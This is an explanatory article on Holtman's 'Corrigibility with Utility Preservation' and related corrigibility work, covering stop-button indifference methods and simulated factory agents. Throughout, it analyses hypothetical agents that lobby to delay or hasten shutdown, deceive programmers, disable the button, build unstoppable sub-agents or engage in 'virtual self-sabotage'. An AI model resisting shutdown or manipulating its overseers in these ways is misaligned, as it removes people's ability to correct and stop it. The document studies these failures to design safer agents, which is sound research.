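# Koen Holtman's "Corrigibility with Utility Preservation" (2019): a safety layer that makes an agent indifferent to its stop button

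## The shutdown problem and what the 2015 paper left open

Corrigibility is the property of an artificial agent that does not resist when authorised people try to stop it or change its goals. Designers give a self-driving car this property by fitting an emergency switch that nothing the car does can damage. Corrigibility is much harder to achieve in an agent that plans ahead, can act on its own hardware and on the people around it, and always picks the action that scores best by some fixed measure. Koen Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, proposed a safety layer for such agents. The layer is an addition to the agent's scoring rule, meant to ensure that the agent gains nothing by hastening, delaying or preventing the press of its stop button. The paper first appeared in August 2019, and the second version, of April 2020, keeps the mathematics but changes the notation.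 Holtman's paper addresses a problem that four researchers described in 2015 and declared wide open.

### Why a utility maximiser resists

In Holtman's model, time runs in steps. A reward function scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces later scores more than earlier ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the discounted scores. With γ = 0.9, the value in all of Holtman's published simulations, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 the step after that. An agent that earns 10 at every step forever has a utility of 100. When the results of its actions are uncertain, the agent weights the utility of each possible future by its probability and takes the action with the highest average.

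Switching this agent off would leave it with 0. If someone prepares to do so, any way of preventing it that loses the agent less than 100 leaves the agent better off, even though nobody programmed it with a survival instinct.

The same calculation applies when programmers try to change the agent's goals. Holtman writes V(r, s x) for the utility, scored by reward function r, that an agent with reward function s will achieve from world state x. The notation has two reward functions because the agent that judges a plan today may have a different one from the agent that carries it out tomorrow. If the programmers leave an r-agent alone, it expects V(r, r x). If they replace r with s, the successor pursues s, but today's agent still judges the result by r and expects V(r, s x). Provided the rest of the world reacts in the same way to both functions, V(r, s x) cannot exceed V(r, r x), because no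 agent does better by r than one that maximises r. The agent therefore has an incentive to block the replacement, which is the "utility preservation" of Holtman's title.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent that maximises U will judge a correction to its goals by U, and rate it badly, even if it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function U*. The agent then has a motive to make the programmers believe that U and U* are the same.

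Researchers disagree about how far this applies to real systems. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not dispute the proofs but points to their assumptions, such as the condition that an agent cares only about the results of tampering with its button, not the tampering itself. Thorstad also objects that a real agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, so an action that serves one goal need not serve them all taken together. That objection seems fair against forecasts about systems whose goals nobody has written down. It is weaker against the agents in Holtman's and Soares's models, where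 the utility function is written out and gives obedience no weight of its own.

### Five requirements, and why no fixed reward meets them

Soares and colleagues used the shutdown button as a small case of correction in general, not as a proposal for real machines. They first rejected two easy fixes. One is to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function. In their example, an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The other is to add penalties for actions such as deception and blocking the button. An agent that stands to gain from deceiving its programmers will then search for a kind of deception that the penalty's definition misses, and Soares and colleagues would rather have an agent that never searches for one.

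Their requirements for a utility function, usually cited as desiderata 1 to 5, come to this:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get anyone else to press it.
4. The agent has an incentive to build sub-agents, or turn itself into a successor agent, only if these obey shutdown commands too.
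5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal.

Designers still measure their work against this list. For example, the design in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is meant to meet the first three items and the last, and an extension is meant to meet the fourth.

The model behind the list has three steps. The agent takes an action a1, observes whether the programmers press the button, and then takes an action a2. The utility function for normal operation, U_N, is the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to write down what they want. A second utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one function U.

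The obvious combination uses U_N if no press comes and U_S if one does, with U_S paying a fixed sum c for a proper shutdown and less for anything else. Some invented numbers show the trouble. Say that an honest first action leads to a U_N score of 10 if no press follows, and that the programmers press half the time. A deceptive first action costs 1 point, leaving 9, but cuts the probability of a press to one in ten. With c = 0, honesty has an expected score of 5 and deception has 8.1, so the agent deceives. It goes on preferring deception until c reaches 7.75. In general the deceptive action wins whenever c is below

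v − pχ/δ,

where v is the deceptive action's own score without a press, χ is what it costs compared with honesty, p is the probability that no press follows honesty, and δ is how much deception adds to that probability.

If c is too high, the agent errs in the other direction. For example, if an action also loses the agent 1 point but provokes the programmers into pressing the button nine times in ten, the agent prefers it to honesty once c exceeds 10.25. Soares and colleagues regard this as possibly very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

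Any c between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe against these two manipulations. The less an agent has to give up to carry out a manipulation, the narrower this range becomes. If it gives up nothing, only c = 10 is safe, which is exactly what the agent could have had without a press. The right value of c also changes with the agent's circumstances. If c is right at the start and the agent then wins the lottery, it would lose more from shutdown than c makes up for. If it instead suffers a loss, it would be better off with the button pressed.

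### Making the agent indifferent

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) had already described a way to make the balance adjust automatically. In his scenario, a person has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong's remedy is to choose a chance event X that decides whether the explosives go off, and to change the AI's utility in the worlds where they do. He takes the utility u of each such world, subtracts the average over all the detonation worlds with the same history up to X, and adds the average over the worlds with that history where nothing explodes. The two outcomes then have the same expected value for any u, and nobody needs to understand u to make the change.

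One could also try to make the AI believe that the button will never work. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) argues against this because "the button will never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and because giving a potential superintelligence false beliefs may have unpredictable effects. In an earlier forum post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, he added that such an AI could work out that humans had tampered with its beliefs and might then correct them, since it would still prefer to survive. Indifference instead changes what the agent values and leaves its beliefs accurate.

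The 2015 version covers changes of goal as well as destruction. An agent maximises u, and a signal tells it to switch to v. Write u→v for the event that the signal gets through and u→u for the very unlikely event that something blocks it. On receiving the signal the agent adopts, apart from a constant, the utility function

v − E(v|u→v) + E(u|u→u).

The term E(u|u→u) adds the utility the agent would expect if it kept u, while −E(v|u→v) subtracts the utility it expects under v after the switch. If the agent expects 100 from keeping u and 30 from switching to v, its expected score after the switch is 30 − 30 + 100 = 100, the same as before. Armstrong proves that the agent acts as a pure u-maximiser until the switch and a pure v-maximiser afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. He also concedes that an indifferent agent has no incentive to preserve the button and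 might dismantle it for raw materials.

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as one of the four, fitted a variant of this into their three-step model. Without a press, U is U_N. With a press it is U_S plus a correction term that depends on the first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The first part of f is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have expected had no press come, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second part is a penalty equal to the utility the agent expects from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press. Because f is already fixed when the agent chooses a2, it cannot affect that choice. After a press the agent therefore picks the a2 that maximizes U_S alone, which satisfies desideratum 1. This also lets one compute f without circularity, even though expected U_S depends on a2, the choice of a2 depends on U, and U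 contains f.

In total, the expected value of U is E[U_N | no press; a1], with or without a press. The agent will therefore not sacrifice any expected U_N just to make a press more or less likely. Until it sees the button pressed, it acts like a U_N-maximiser that believes the button will not be pressed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of behaviour "effective disbelief". They compare it to an agent that gets the same fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads. That agent will bet on tails at any odds, as if heads were impossible, even though it knows heads may come up.

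### Two failures

Effective disbelief also causes a problem, because an agent that plans as though the button will never be pressed has no reason to use resources to stay ready for a press. Soares's Theorem 6 shows that, between two first actions, the agent takes the one that is better for U_N, however small the advantage and however badly the action damages its ability to shut down.

The 2015 paper describes an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that safe software, which halts the machines on a shutdown command, scores 100 under U_N if the button is not pressed and 50 under U_S if it is. Careless software scores 100.01 under U_N but minus one million under U_S, because the machines keep running after the press. With the safe software, the correction term f is 50, so the agent's total after a press is 100. With the careless software, f is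 1,000,100.01, which cancels the loss and brings the total after a press to 100.01. The careless software therefore scores higher whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent writes it, and desideratum 4 fails.

Soares and colleagues remark that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure. Armstrong was less sure. In his paper of the same year, he lists, among other problems, that his agent might not preserve its value-updating machinery or could create sub-agents that lack it.

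The other failure comes from conditioning the expectation on "no press". Let U_N be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the toss expects 5. Suppose it can instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the bonus in f still gives the agent the full 10. The agent builds the arm because it expects 10 with it and only 5 without it.

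The earlier guarantee does not rule this out because the arm ties the press to bad news as well as changing how likely it is, and the agent's score counts only the cases without a press. The same reasoning favours gambles at any odds, as long as a press follows every loss. An agent that cannot reach its button could commit itself to destructive acts after each piece of bad news so that people press the button, which breaks desideratum 3. If the agent expects people to shut it down after what it considers very good news, it has a reason to change those people, which breaks desideratum 2.

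Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable. They likened the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what it would be evidence for, and which the philosopher David Lewis had criticised as a policy of "managing the news". An agent using counterfactual reasoning would instead consider how the coin would land if the button were simply held unpressed. The arm makes no difference to that, and the answer is 5 either way. A 2016 design by Taylor takes a similar approach. According to Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, it scores the agent under an intervention on the instruction, and so also gives the agent reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building sub-agents that disobey. It does not give the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed.

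They were more pessimistic about Theorem 6, since the compensating term that causes it is close to the core of the method. They also saw a conflict between desiderata 4 and 5. Desideratum 5 seems to require that the agent behave exactly like a U_N-maximiser before the press, but such an agent will skip every precaution that doesn't increase U_N, including those needed for desideratum 4. Somebody has to decide how much of its resources the agent should devote to these precautions. There has to be a limit, because the agent might otherwise use up its resources checking and rechecking that it can still shut down.

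### Holtman's claim

Holtman has a doctorate in software design and had been, among other things, an experimental physicist, a developer of technical standards and a systems architect in an industrial research lab. He quit his job and wrote the paper, his first on AI safety, during a sabbatical he paid for with his savings.

Holtman replaces U_N and U_S, which score a whole history at once, with reward functions R_N and R_S, which score each step. He also replaces the correction function f with a new one, f_c. In the 2015 model, the agent's utility function sits outside the world, where nothing can damage or rewrite it. Holtman calls such an agent "Platonic" and blames part of the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour on that modelling choice. His own agent keeps its reward function inside the world, so it can lose the function and has a reason to protect it.

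Holtman tried out these changes on a simulated car factory. He claims that they satisfy all five desiderata and a sixth of his own, about keeping the shutdown equipment in working order. His claim covers "a large set of non-hostile universes", roughly those that contain no force able to break the agent's safety features. He writes that his paper "closes the major open points" of the problem that the 2015 paper left wide open, though he leaves open how well an agent's safety holds up after a successful attack.

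## How the correction function removes the reason to lobby

In Holtman's test case, an agent runs a car factory. In each time step its assembly line can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. People like petrol cars at first, and the agent's reward function gives 2 for each new petrol car and 1 for each new electric car. After long deliberation, people decide to end petrol car production and press a stop button. From then on, each new petrol car scores −2, while each new electric car still scores 1. Holtman suggests interpreting the button press as a new law against selling petrol cars, and the scores as profit margins.

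If the agent does not interfere, the button press comes at the end of step 6. But the agent can lobby by building nine petrol cars instead of ten and using the spare capacity to influence the political process, which makes the press come earlier or later. The agent's lobbying power is the number of time steps by which one such action moves the press. It represents the combined effect of the agent's intelligence, the loopholes that remain in any rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist.

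The simulated agent does not learn. It predicts the future by running a copy of the program that simulates its world, so its forecasts are perfect. It then finds the best plan for all 25 steps of the factory's life. Holtman calls it superintelligent in the sense that no agent could do better in that world. The results are therefore exact, but only for a world where the agent has five possible actions.

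Without any correction, the agent obeys the button but also lobbies to delay the press. It does so at all 15 lobbying powers above zero that Holtman tried, from 0.1 to 5, and at 1.5 and above the button is never pressed within the factory's lifetime. Delay benefits the agent because a step of petrol production earns 20 points, while a step of electric production earns 10. At a lobbying power of 0.1, the agent lobbies once, in step 6, and gives up one car, worth 2 points. In return it gets one more step of petrol production, which adds 10 points, or 9 after discounting.

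Adjusting the scores can remove the incentive to lobby, but the designers must find the right balance before they switch the agent on. With the lobbying power at 0.6, Holtman varied what an electric car earns after the press. At 2 points, the same as a petrol car earns before the press, the agent does not lobby. It delays the press at 1.5 points and hastens it at 2.5. The fixed shutdown reward c in the 2015 model had the same weakness. If people instead chose the number when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to lobby over that choice. Holtman therefore adopts Armstrong's idea of having the agent compute the balance itself at the moment of the press.

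### The reward function and its correction

Holtman's full reward function R has three cases:

- R'_N, as long as nobody has pressed the button;
- R_S + f_c, in the one step that directly follows the press;
- R_S, in every step after that.

R'_N is the normal reward function R_N plus a penalty g_c, which protects the agent's ability to shut down properly. For the moment one can set g_c to zero and treat R'_N and R_N as the same. The correction function is

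f_c = V(R'_N, R'_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x),

where x is the state of the world at the press, apart from the agent's reward function. The first term is what an agent with the normal reward function would achieve from x onwards, and the second is what one with the shutdown reward function would achieve, each by its own scoring. The agent receives the difference once, as a lump sum.

To simplify, suppose the factory runs forever instead of for 25 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, petrol production at 20 per step is worth 200, and electric production at 10 per step is worth 100. So f_c adds 200 − 100 = 100 at the press, and the agent's total from that point is 100 + 100 = 200. One step before the press, its total is 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200. The same is true of every earlier step, so the agent's total is 200 whenever the press comes. If it lobbies, it builds only nine cars in that step, and its total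 falls to 18 + 0.9 × 200 = 198, with no later gain to make up for the loss.

Without f_c, the agent's total at the start would be about 146.9 if the button were pressed after step 6 and 152.2 if it were pressed after step 7, so the agent would accept some loss to delay the press. Both parts of f_c are necessary, as in the 2015 term. With only the first part, the press would be worth 300, and with only the second, it would be worth nothing.

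In the simulation, the agent with f_c builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that. It never lobbies in either direction at any of the five lobbying powers Holtman reports for it, which range from 0.2 to 5.

Holtman's formula had a precedent in Armstrong and O'Rourke's "corrective reward" for an agent that switches from one reward function to another. This reward equals the best total the agent could expect under the old function minus the total it expects under the new one. Their agent receives it at a time fixed in advance, whereas Holtman ties it to a button press whose timing the agent can influence.

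### What the proofs cover

Holtman proves that his agent meets desiderata 1 and 5 by showing that it always chooses the same action as a simpler agent would. From the second step after the press, R equals R_S in every future the agent can reach, so it acts as an agent with R_S would. In the step directly after the press, it ranks its options by R_S plus f_c. Like the 2015 term, f_c does not depend on what the agent does next, so it cannot change which option is best. The agent therefore acts as an agent with R_S would from the press onwards, as desideratum 1 requires.

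After a press, the agent goes on to earn V(R_S, R_S x), but f_c subtracts exactly that amount and adds V(R'_N, R'_N x). At the press, the agent's total therefore equals that of an R'_N agent in the same situation. Before the press, the agent's rewards are also those of R'_N. In any state before the press, it therefore assigns each action the same value as an R'_N agent would, whether or not a press might follow, and chooses the same action. This is desideratum 5, except that R'_N takes the place of R_N.

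The proofs need three constraints, which in words come to this:

- **C1:** whichever of R, R'_N and R_S an agent has, it always chooses an action that keeps its reward function unchanged and stops anything else from changing it.
- **C2:** the score that a reward function gives to an event does not depend on which of the three functions the agent has.
- **C3:** the rest of the world responds to an action in the same way, whichever of the three functions is in the agent's computing core.

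Every reward function in the paper satisfies C2. Holtman thinks engineers could approximate C3 very closely, and a second version of his design doesn't need it. C1 matters most, because it assumes that the reward function is preserved. Holtman gives separate arguments that the agent has an incentive to preserve it, but he says that whether C1 holds in practice depends on how robustly people build the agent and on the society around it. He also extends the result to agents that learn, as long as their estimates of how the world works are consistent enough at any given time.

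The proof for desideratum 5 also shows that the corrected agent lobbies only when an R'_N agent would find lobbying useful. An R'_N agent would go on making petrol cars whether or not the button was pressed. In the factory, it would make one fewer car each time it lobbied and gain nothing in return.

The corrected agent's calculations include an exact forecast of the button press, and this forecast affects its actions in some corner cases. Holtman therefore warns that it is not quite accurate to say the agent believes nobody will ever press the button, though he uses similar language himself. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) presents agents that work out the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then perform that action in the real one. In a later forum comment, Holtman said that the agents of the 2019 paper can be understood in the same way.

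### Earlier correction terms in the same factory

Holtman also tried two correction terms based on the 2015 term, which has two expectations, one conditional on the stop button not being pressed and the other on it being pressed. In his translation of the 2015 term, the calculation starts one step before the press and includes the action the agent took in that step.

The simulated agent often knows for certain that the stop button is about to be pressed. The average over futures without a press is then undefined, because those futures have probability zero. Holtman had the simulator use zero as the average, which he admits is somewhat arbitrary, and the agent went back to delaying the press. No other constant would have produced the right balance either. The fault arises partly because the agent in the factory simulation foresees everything, whereas the agent in the 2015 model only has probabilities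 for what the programmers will do.

Holtman then left out the two conditions, which made the term well defined but created a different problem. The calculation still starts one step back, so it counts the last action before the press a second time. If the agent built nine petrol cars in that step, they score 18 under R_N and −18 under R_S, and the subtraction yields an unintended bonus of 36. Later rewards are discounted, so the bonus is worth more if the press comes earlier. The agent lobbies for an earlier press whenever this gain exceeds the value of the cars it gives up.

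| Lobbying power | No correction | 2015 term | 2015 term without conditions | f_c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | delays | delays | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 0.5 | delays | delays | no lobbying | no lobbying |
| 1.0 | delays | delays | hastens | no lobbying |
| 2.0 | delays | delays | hastens | no lobbying |
| 5.0 | delays | delays | hastens | no lobbying |

The calculation of f_c starts from the state at the press, so it does not count any action twice. It also changes the agent's reward function instead of selecting futures without a press, so it does not average over impossible events. Holtman later saw this second difference as the main point. He wrote that Soares and colleagues had used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual, and that he no longer fully supported his 2019 view that their "Platonic" agent model partly caused the problem.

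### When pressing the button costs nothing

The 2015 paper's coin example tests this difference. In it, an agent builds an arm that presses the button after a bad result. In Holtman's version, the agent can gamble in step 3. It builds 20 petrol cars in that step if it wins, but if it loses, it builds none and the arm presses the button. Building the arm takes no resources, and Holtman switched off lobbying to keep the results simple.

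With the 2015 term, the agent gambles at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, from 0.3 to 0.7. With f_c, it refuses at 0.3 and 0.4, is indifferent at 0.5, and gambles at 0.6 and 0.7. In the endless factory, a win is worth 40 + 180 = 220, a loss is worth 0 + 180 = 180, and ordinary production is worth 200. Pressing the button restores the agent's future utility but does not replace the cars it lost in the gamble, so its choice depends only on the odds.

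This removes the incentive to gamble at bad odds, but the agent is still indifferent to what the arm does. If the odds are good, it accepts a gamble that may end with its own button pressed, and Holtman counts this as a failure of desideratum 3. His remedy is to ensure that the arm takes substantial resources to build and that the agent can take the same gamble without the arm, so that it would have no reason to build one.

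In general, desiderata 2 and 3 depend on this sort of loss. In another simulation, the agent can press the button or disable it in step 3, and either action multiplies that step's car production by some factor. When the factor is 0.99, the agent does neither. At 1.00 it is indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone. At 1.01, a gain of only one per cent in a single step's production, it will either press the button or disable it. The correction function cancels the incentive that comes from the change of reward function, but not any other benefit the agent might get from tampering with the button.

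Holtman thinks it is usually not very difficult to make tampering reduce the agent's utility. He sketches a design in which a remote operations centre regularly sends the agent a message that permits it to keep using R_N, signed with a private key that the agent does not know. A process in the agent's computing core checks for these messages and treats their absence as a press of the stop button. To disable this button, the agent would have to forge the messages by breaking the encryption or stealing the key from the centre. The designers could also add a penalty to R_N for any object that enters a safety zone around the core and the receiver, although the agent may find loopholes in how they define the zone.

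The design makes it much harder to disable the button than to press it, because an agent that blocked its own receiver would stop itself. Holtman accepts this imbalance because he considers an agent that silently disables its button more dangerous. But disabling the button has to leave the agent worse off by its own measure, after it has counted every side benefit. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), a follow-up in which people can replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal, gives an example of such a benefit. The agent is indifferent to the signal that reaches its core, but not to the physical terminal, whose parts might be useful for repairing broken sensors.

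The follow-up paper also describes a world in which a corrected agent makes a real sacrifice to lobby. If the factory keeps making petrol cars after people update the reward function, they conclude that something has broken, and three steps later they attack the factory and destroy its petrol-car equipment. The corrected agent would never provoke this attack, because it switches to electric cars as soon as it gets the update. But its compensation is based on what an agent that ignored the update would have earned, and that agent would have been attacked. The compensation is therefore too small to make up for the update, and the corrected agent delays the update at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8. At 1.0 and above it stops lobbying, because an agent that ignored the update could then hold off the attack by itself. This is consistent with the proof for desideratum 5, which guarantees just that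 the corrected agent acts like an agent that cares only about the old reward function. Such an agent would also want to delay an update that leads to an attack.

### The price of indifference

The agent does not use its knowledge of the coming button press when it decides what to build. In one simulation, it can stop production for a step to install equipment that doubles petrol output to 20 cars. It does so even in step 6, just before the press, and never uses the equipment. In the endless factory, this investment would raise the value of normal running to 400 and f_c to 300. The agent would give up 20 points in step 6 to have 400 instead of 200 from the next step on, and the extra 200 would all be compensation for cars that nobody will build.

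The agent also neglects investments that would pay off after the button is pressed. When Holtman offers it an improvement to the assembly line for electric cars, it accepts only if the new line builds at least 25 cars per step. It rejects a line that builds 20, which would double the line's output for the rest of the factory's life, because 20 electric cars earn no more than the ten petrol cars it expects to keep making.

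Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies under the current rules until the policy changes, even when its staff know that the change is coming and why. He also sees a benefit in it, because a project team that plans as if its budget and goals were certain does not lobby senior management to keep them. The drawback in the factory is wasted equipment, and the waste grows with the size of the investments the agent can make before a correction.

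Holtman (2019) pointed out in *New paper*, the forum thread that announced his work, that an indifferent agent which suspects people of planning to press the button also has no motive to investigate why, unless R_N itself rewards such curiosity. Knowing their motives would help the agent stop or delay them, but it gains nothing by doing either.

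## How the agent keeps its shutdown behaviour intact

An agent that does not care whether anyone presses its stop button may also not care whether it could still obey, as Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper showed. Holtman addresses this with a different model of the agent, which protects its reward function, and an extra penalty, which protects the machinery it needs after someone presses the button.

### A reward function inside the world

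Because the agent's reward function is now part of the world, Holtman splits the state of the world into r, the reward function stored in the agent's computing core, and x, everything else. The agent's own actions, people, or a hardware fault can change r. At each step the agent follows whatever reward function is in its core, but it judges its successors by its current function.

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that agents of this kind have an incentive to keep their future reward functions equivalent to the present one. This result extends less obviously to R_S, the reward function that applies after the stop button is pressed. The correction function f_c is meant to cancel R_S out of the agent's planning before the press, so one might expect the agent to have no incentive to preserve R_S.

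The endless factory shows why the agent does mind. At the press, its total has three parts: the R_S score of what its successor will really do, plus the first term of f_c, minus the second. With everything intact, these come to

100 + 200 − 100 = 200.

Now suppose that a fault changes the petrol reward in R_S from −2 to 2 before the press. The successor will go on building petrol cars. Today's agent still scores those cars at −2 each, which comes to −200. But the second term of f_c is what an agent with the correct R_S would achieve from x, and x has suffered no damage, so that term is still 100. The total becomes

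−200 + 200 − 100 = −100.

The fault makes the agent lose 300 points when the button is pressed. If the press comes after step 6, that loss is about 197 points when discounted to step 3, so the agent would give up as many as 98 petrol cars to prevent it. The 2015 term did not protect the shutdown behaviour in this way, because it compensated the agent for any damage done by its own first action.

Holtman proves the general result for an agent whose stop button has some chance of being pressed, provided the altered successor would be corrigible. The agent resists only "material" changes, those that lead the successor to act in ways that score lower under the original function. In a simulation, the agent can rewrite one number in its reward function in step 3 without losing any car production. It is indifferent to raising the petrol reward in R_S from −2 to 0.5, because electric cars still earn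 more. It refuses to raise the reward to 1 or higher. At 1, the successor might build either kind of car.

Holtman included the term in f_c that cancels R_S, but it doesn't cancel the loss in this proof because it refers to an agent whose R_S is intact. In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a different design from 2024, its author johnswentworth suspected a mistake in the proof, most likely that Holtman had forgotten this term.

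A commenter in the *New paper* thread worried that a learned model might work out how to disable a corrigibility layer added after training. Holtman replied that the agent might know how to do this, but that the layer also gives the agent an incentive to preserve the layer.

### Machinery the agent would let go

The calculation comes out differently when the damage is to x. Suppose the agent's machinery for electric cars has broken down by the time of the press. The best it can then do under R_S is to build nothing, which scores 0. But an agent with a perfect R_S would also score 0 from the same x, so the total is

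0 + 200 − 0 = 200,

exactly what it was with the machinery intact. The agent will not pay even one car to save it.

Holtman's simulation confirms this. A physical process will disable electric production in step 10 unless the agent acts in step 3, which would mean making one fewer car. An agent without any correction function acts, but the agent with f_c does not, and the factory stands idle from step 10. This is the result of Theorem 6 again, and moving the reward function into the world does not change it. The building-site example in the 2015 paper is another such case, since the careless control software runs on machines outside the agent's core. The outside reward function can therefore explain only part of the 2015 failure.

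For the rest, Holtman relies on the penalty g_c, which subtracts 10,000 points in every step where V(R_S, R_S x) is below 5, meaning that an agent with the shutdown reward function could no longer reach a utility of 5 from the current state. Without the electric machinery, each step of normal running scores 20 − 10,000, and the total at the button press falls from 200 to −99,800. With this penalty, the agent in the simulation gives up the one car.

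Holtman adds a sixth desideratum to the list of five: the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for minimally successful shutdown behaviour. This requires only minimal success, so the agent may still let lesser damage happen. For example, if a fault halved the electric line's output, V(R_S, R_S x) would fall from 100 to 50, still far above 5, and the agent would not give up a car to prevent it.

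The penalty departs slightly from desideratum 5, which Holtman treats as a permitted exception. Soares and colleagues had asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on staying ready for shutdown. The threshold of 5 limits what Holtman's agent has to preserve, but the penalty of 10,000 hardly limits how much utility it will give up to do so. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of spending one step below the threshold lowers its expected utility by 10 points, as much as losing half a step's petrol production. An agent that is uncertain about its world could still put a great deal of time and effort into checking.

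### Whether g_c makes the agent want the press

One forum reader interpreted g_c as an extra reward for shutting down that f_c does not account for, so the agent would again want someone to press the button. Holtman replied that g_c preserves the agent's actuators, not the button, and creates no incentive to have the button pressed. If it did, the simulated agent would lobby for a press, and the proof would have failed.

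The function g_c is a penalty inside R'_N. The first term of f_c is computed with R'_N, so it already includes the penalty, which therefore applies in full before the press and, through f_c, after it. With the electric machinery gone, the agent's total is −99,800 at the press. One step earlier it is 20 − 10,000 + 0.9 × (−99,800), which is also −99,800, so the agent gains nothing by changing when the press happens. In the simulation with g_c, the agent builds petrol cars, takes the one protective action in step 3, and does not lobby to hasten or delay the press, which comes on schedule after step 6.

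### Sub-agents

Desideratum 4 requires that any agents the main agent builds also obey shutdown commands. In Holtman's test, the main agent can build a second assembly line, which makes only petrol cars and has its own controlling sub-agent. For the same cost, it can build either a version that stops when the main agent sends a signal or one that cannot be stopped.

With f_c alone, the agent is indifferent between building a stoppable line and an unstoppable one, but adding g_c makes it build the stoppable line. Under R_S, an unstoppable line would lose 20 points per step while the main line earns only 10, so V(R_S, R_S x) would be negative and the penalty would apply. The protection again depends on the threshold. An unstoppable line that made four petrol cars per step would lose only 8 points, leaving a net gain of 2 per step, or 20 in the long run, which is enough to avoid the penalty.

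Even with a stoppable line, the agent sends the signal only after the press. The signal takes a step to arrive, so the second line builds ten more petrol cars in the meantime. An uncorrected agent sends the signal one step earlier. Holtman also tried multiplying f_c by 0.9 instead of adding g_c, so that the agent keeps a small stake in what happens after the press. This agent builds the stoppable line too, but it lobbies a little to delay the press.

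johnswentworth argued that Holtman's agent will create successors that resist shutdown. A simple test bears this out for f_c alone. At the start, the agent must choose between two machines and can do nothing afterwards. Both make ten petrol cars per step, but one continues forever while the other switches to electric cars when someone presses the button. The total at the press is −200 + 200 + 200 = 200 with the machine that ignores the button, and 100 + 100 − 100 = 100 with the machine that obeys. The agent is not indifferent here, because the obedient machine reacts to the button directly. It would make electric cars even for an R'_N agent, which lowers the first term of f_c.

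Adding g_c reverses the choice, since the machine that ignores the button incurs the penalty forever. But the obedient machine also incurs it while the button press is four or more steps away, because an agent with R_S would have to put up with its petrol cars until then. If the agent had a weak way to lobby, it would now have a reason to hasten the press. Holtman writes that g_c's contribution does not depend on when the press comes, which is true in his simulations but not in a world where other machines respond to the button themselves.

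The design does not cover a sub-agent that works on only part of the task. Holtman's example is an assembly line for petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so it gives the engines no negative score, and neither f_c nor g_c gives the agent a reason to make the line stoppable. Holtman argues, but does not prove, that an advanced agent in an unpredictable world will not know exactly which sub-goals it will pursue later, so it should prefer sub-agents that it can stop and redirect, even at some extra cost. He assumes that this incentive is enough to satisfy desideratum 4, but welcomes additional safeguards.

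The argument plausibly shows that the main agent will have control, but the agent might still not use that control after a press. If running the engine line does not lower R_S, an agent with R_S may leave it running. Holtman suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than others, or that designers could write penalties for unstoppable sub-agents into R_S or g_c. These penalties would need precise definitions of "stopped" and of which sub-agents the agent has created. He imagines that the agent has founded and subsidises a hobby club where people build petrol engines for fun. After a press the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

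Soares and colleagues had met the same difficulty in their building site example. Halting all the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, and dismantling a half-finished building could keep parts of the agent running for days. In his second version, Holtman proposes that R_S make the agent quickly accept an authorised update to R_N. People could include instructions for stopping a particular activity in that update, so they wouldn't have to define full shutdown in advance.

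### Sabotage in an imagined future

Holtman could not complete the proofs for f_c without constraint C3, which requires that the rest of the world not respond to which reward function is in the agent's core. He therefore asked what an agent could gain by violating C3. He found that it could build a device that reads the core and cuts electric production if R_S is there.

The device never acts in reality. After a press, the core still contains the full function R, of which R_S is only one case. But the second term of f_c describes an imagined agent whose core holds R_S alone, and the device would ruin that agent's production. If it cut the production to nothing, the total at the press would be

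100 + 200 − 0 = 300.

The agent gains 100 points without losing any electric cars. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage". Discounting makes the gain worth more if it comes sooner, so the agent also starts lobbying for the stop button to be pressed earlier. It does this at all five lobbying powers Holtman reports, from 0.6 to 1.5. The penalty g_c does not stop it, because a device that leaves the imagined agent a utility of exactly 5 avoids the penalty and still brings the total to 295.

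One remedy is to make the device impossible to build. Agents with R and with R_S behave identically after a press, so the device has to detect which function is inside the core. Designers could try to prevent this by shielding the core and surrounding it with noise generators. Holtman finds this unsatisfying because an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might build a detector that could never work, and it would gain the same bonus as long as it believed the detector worked.

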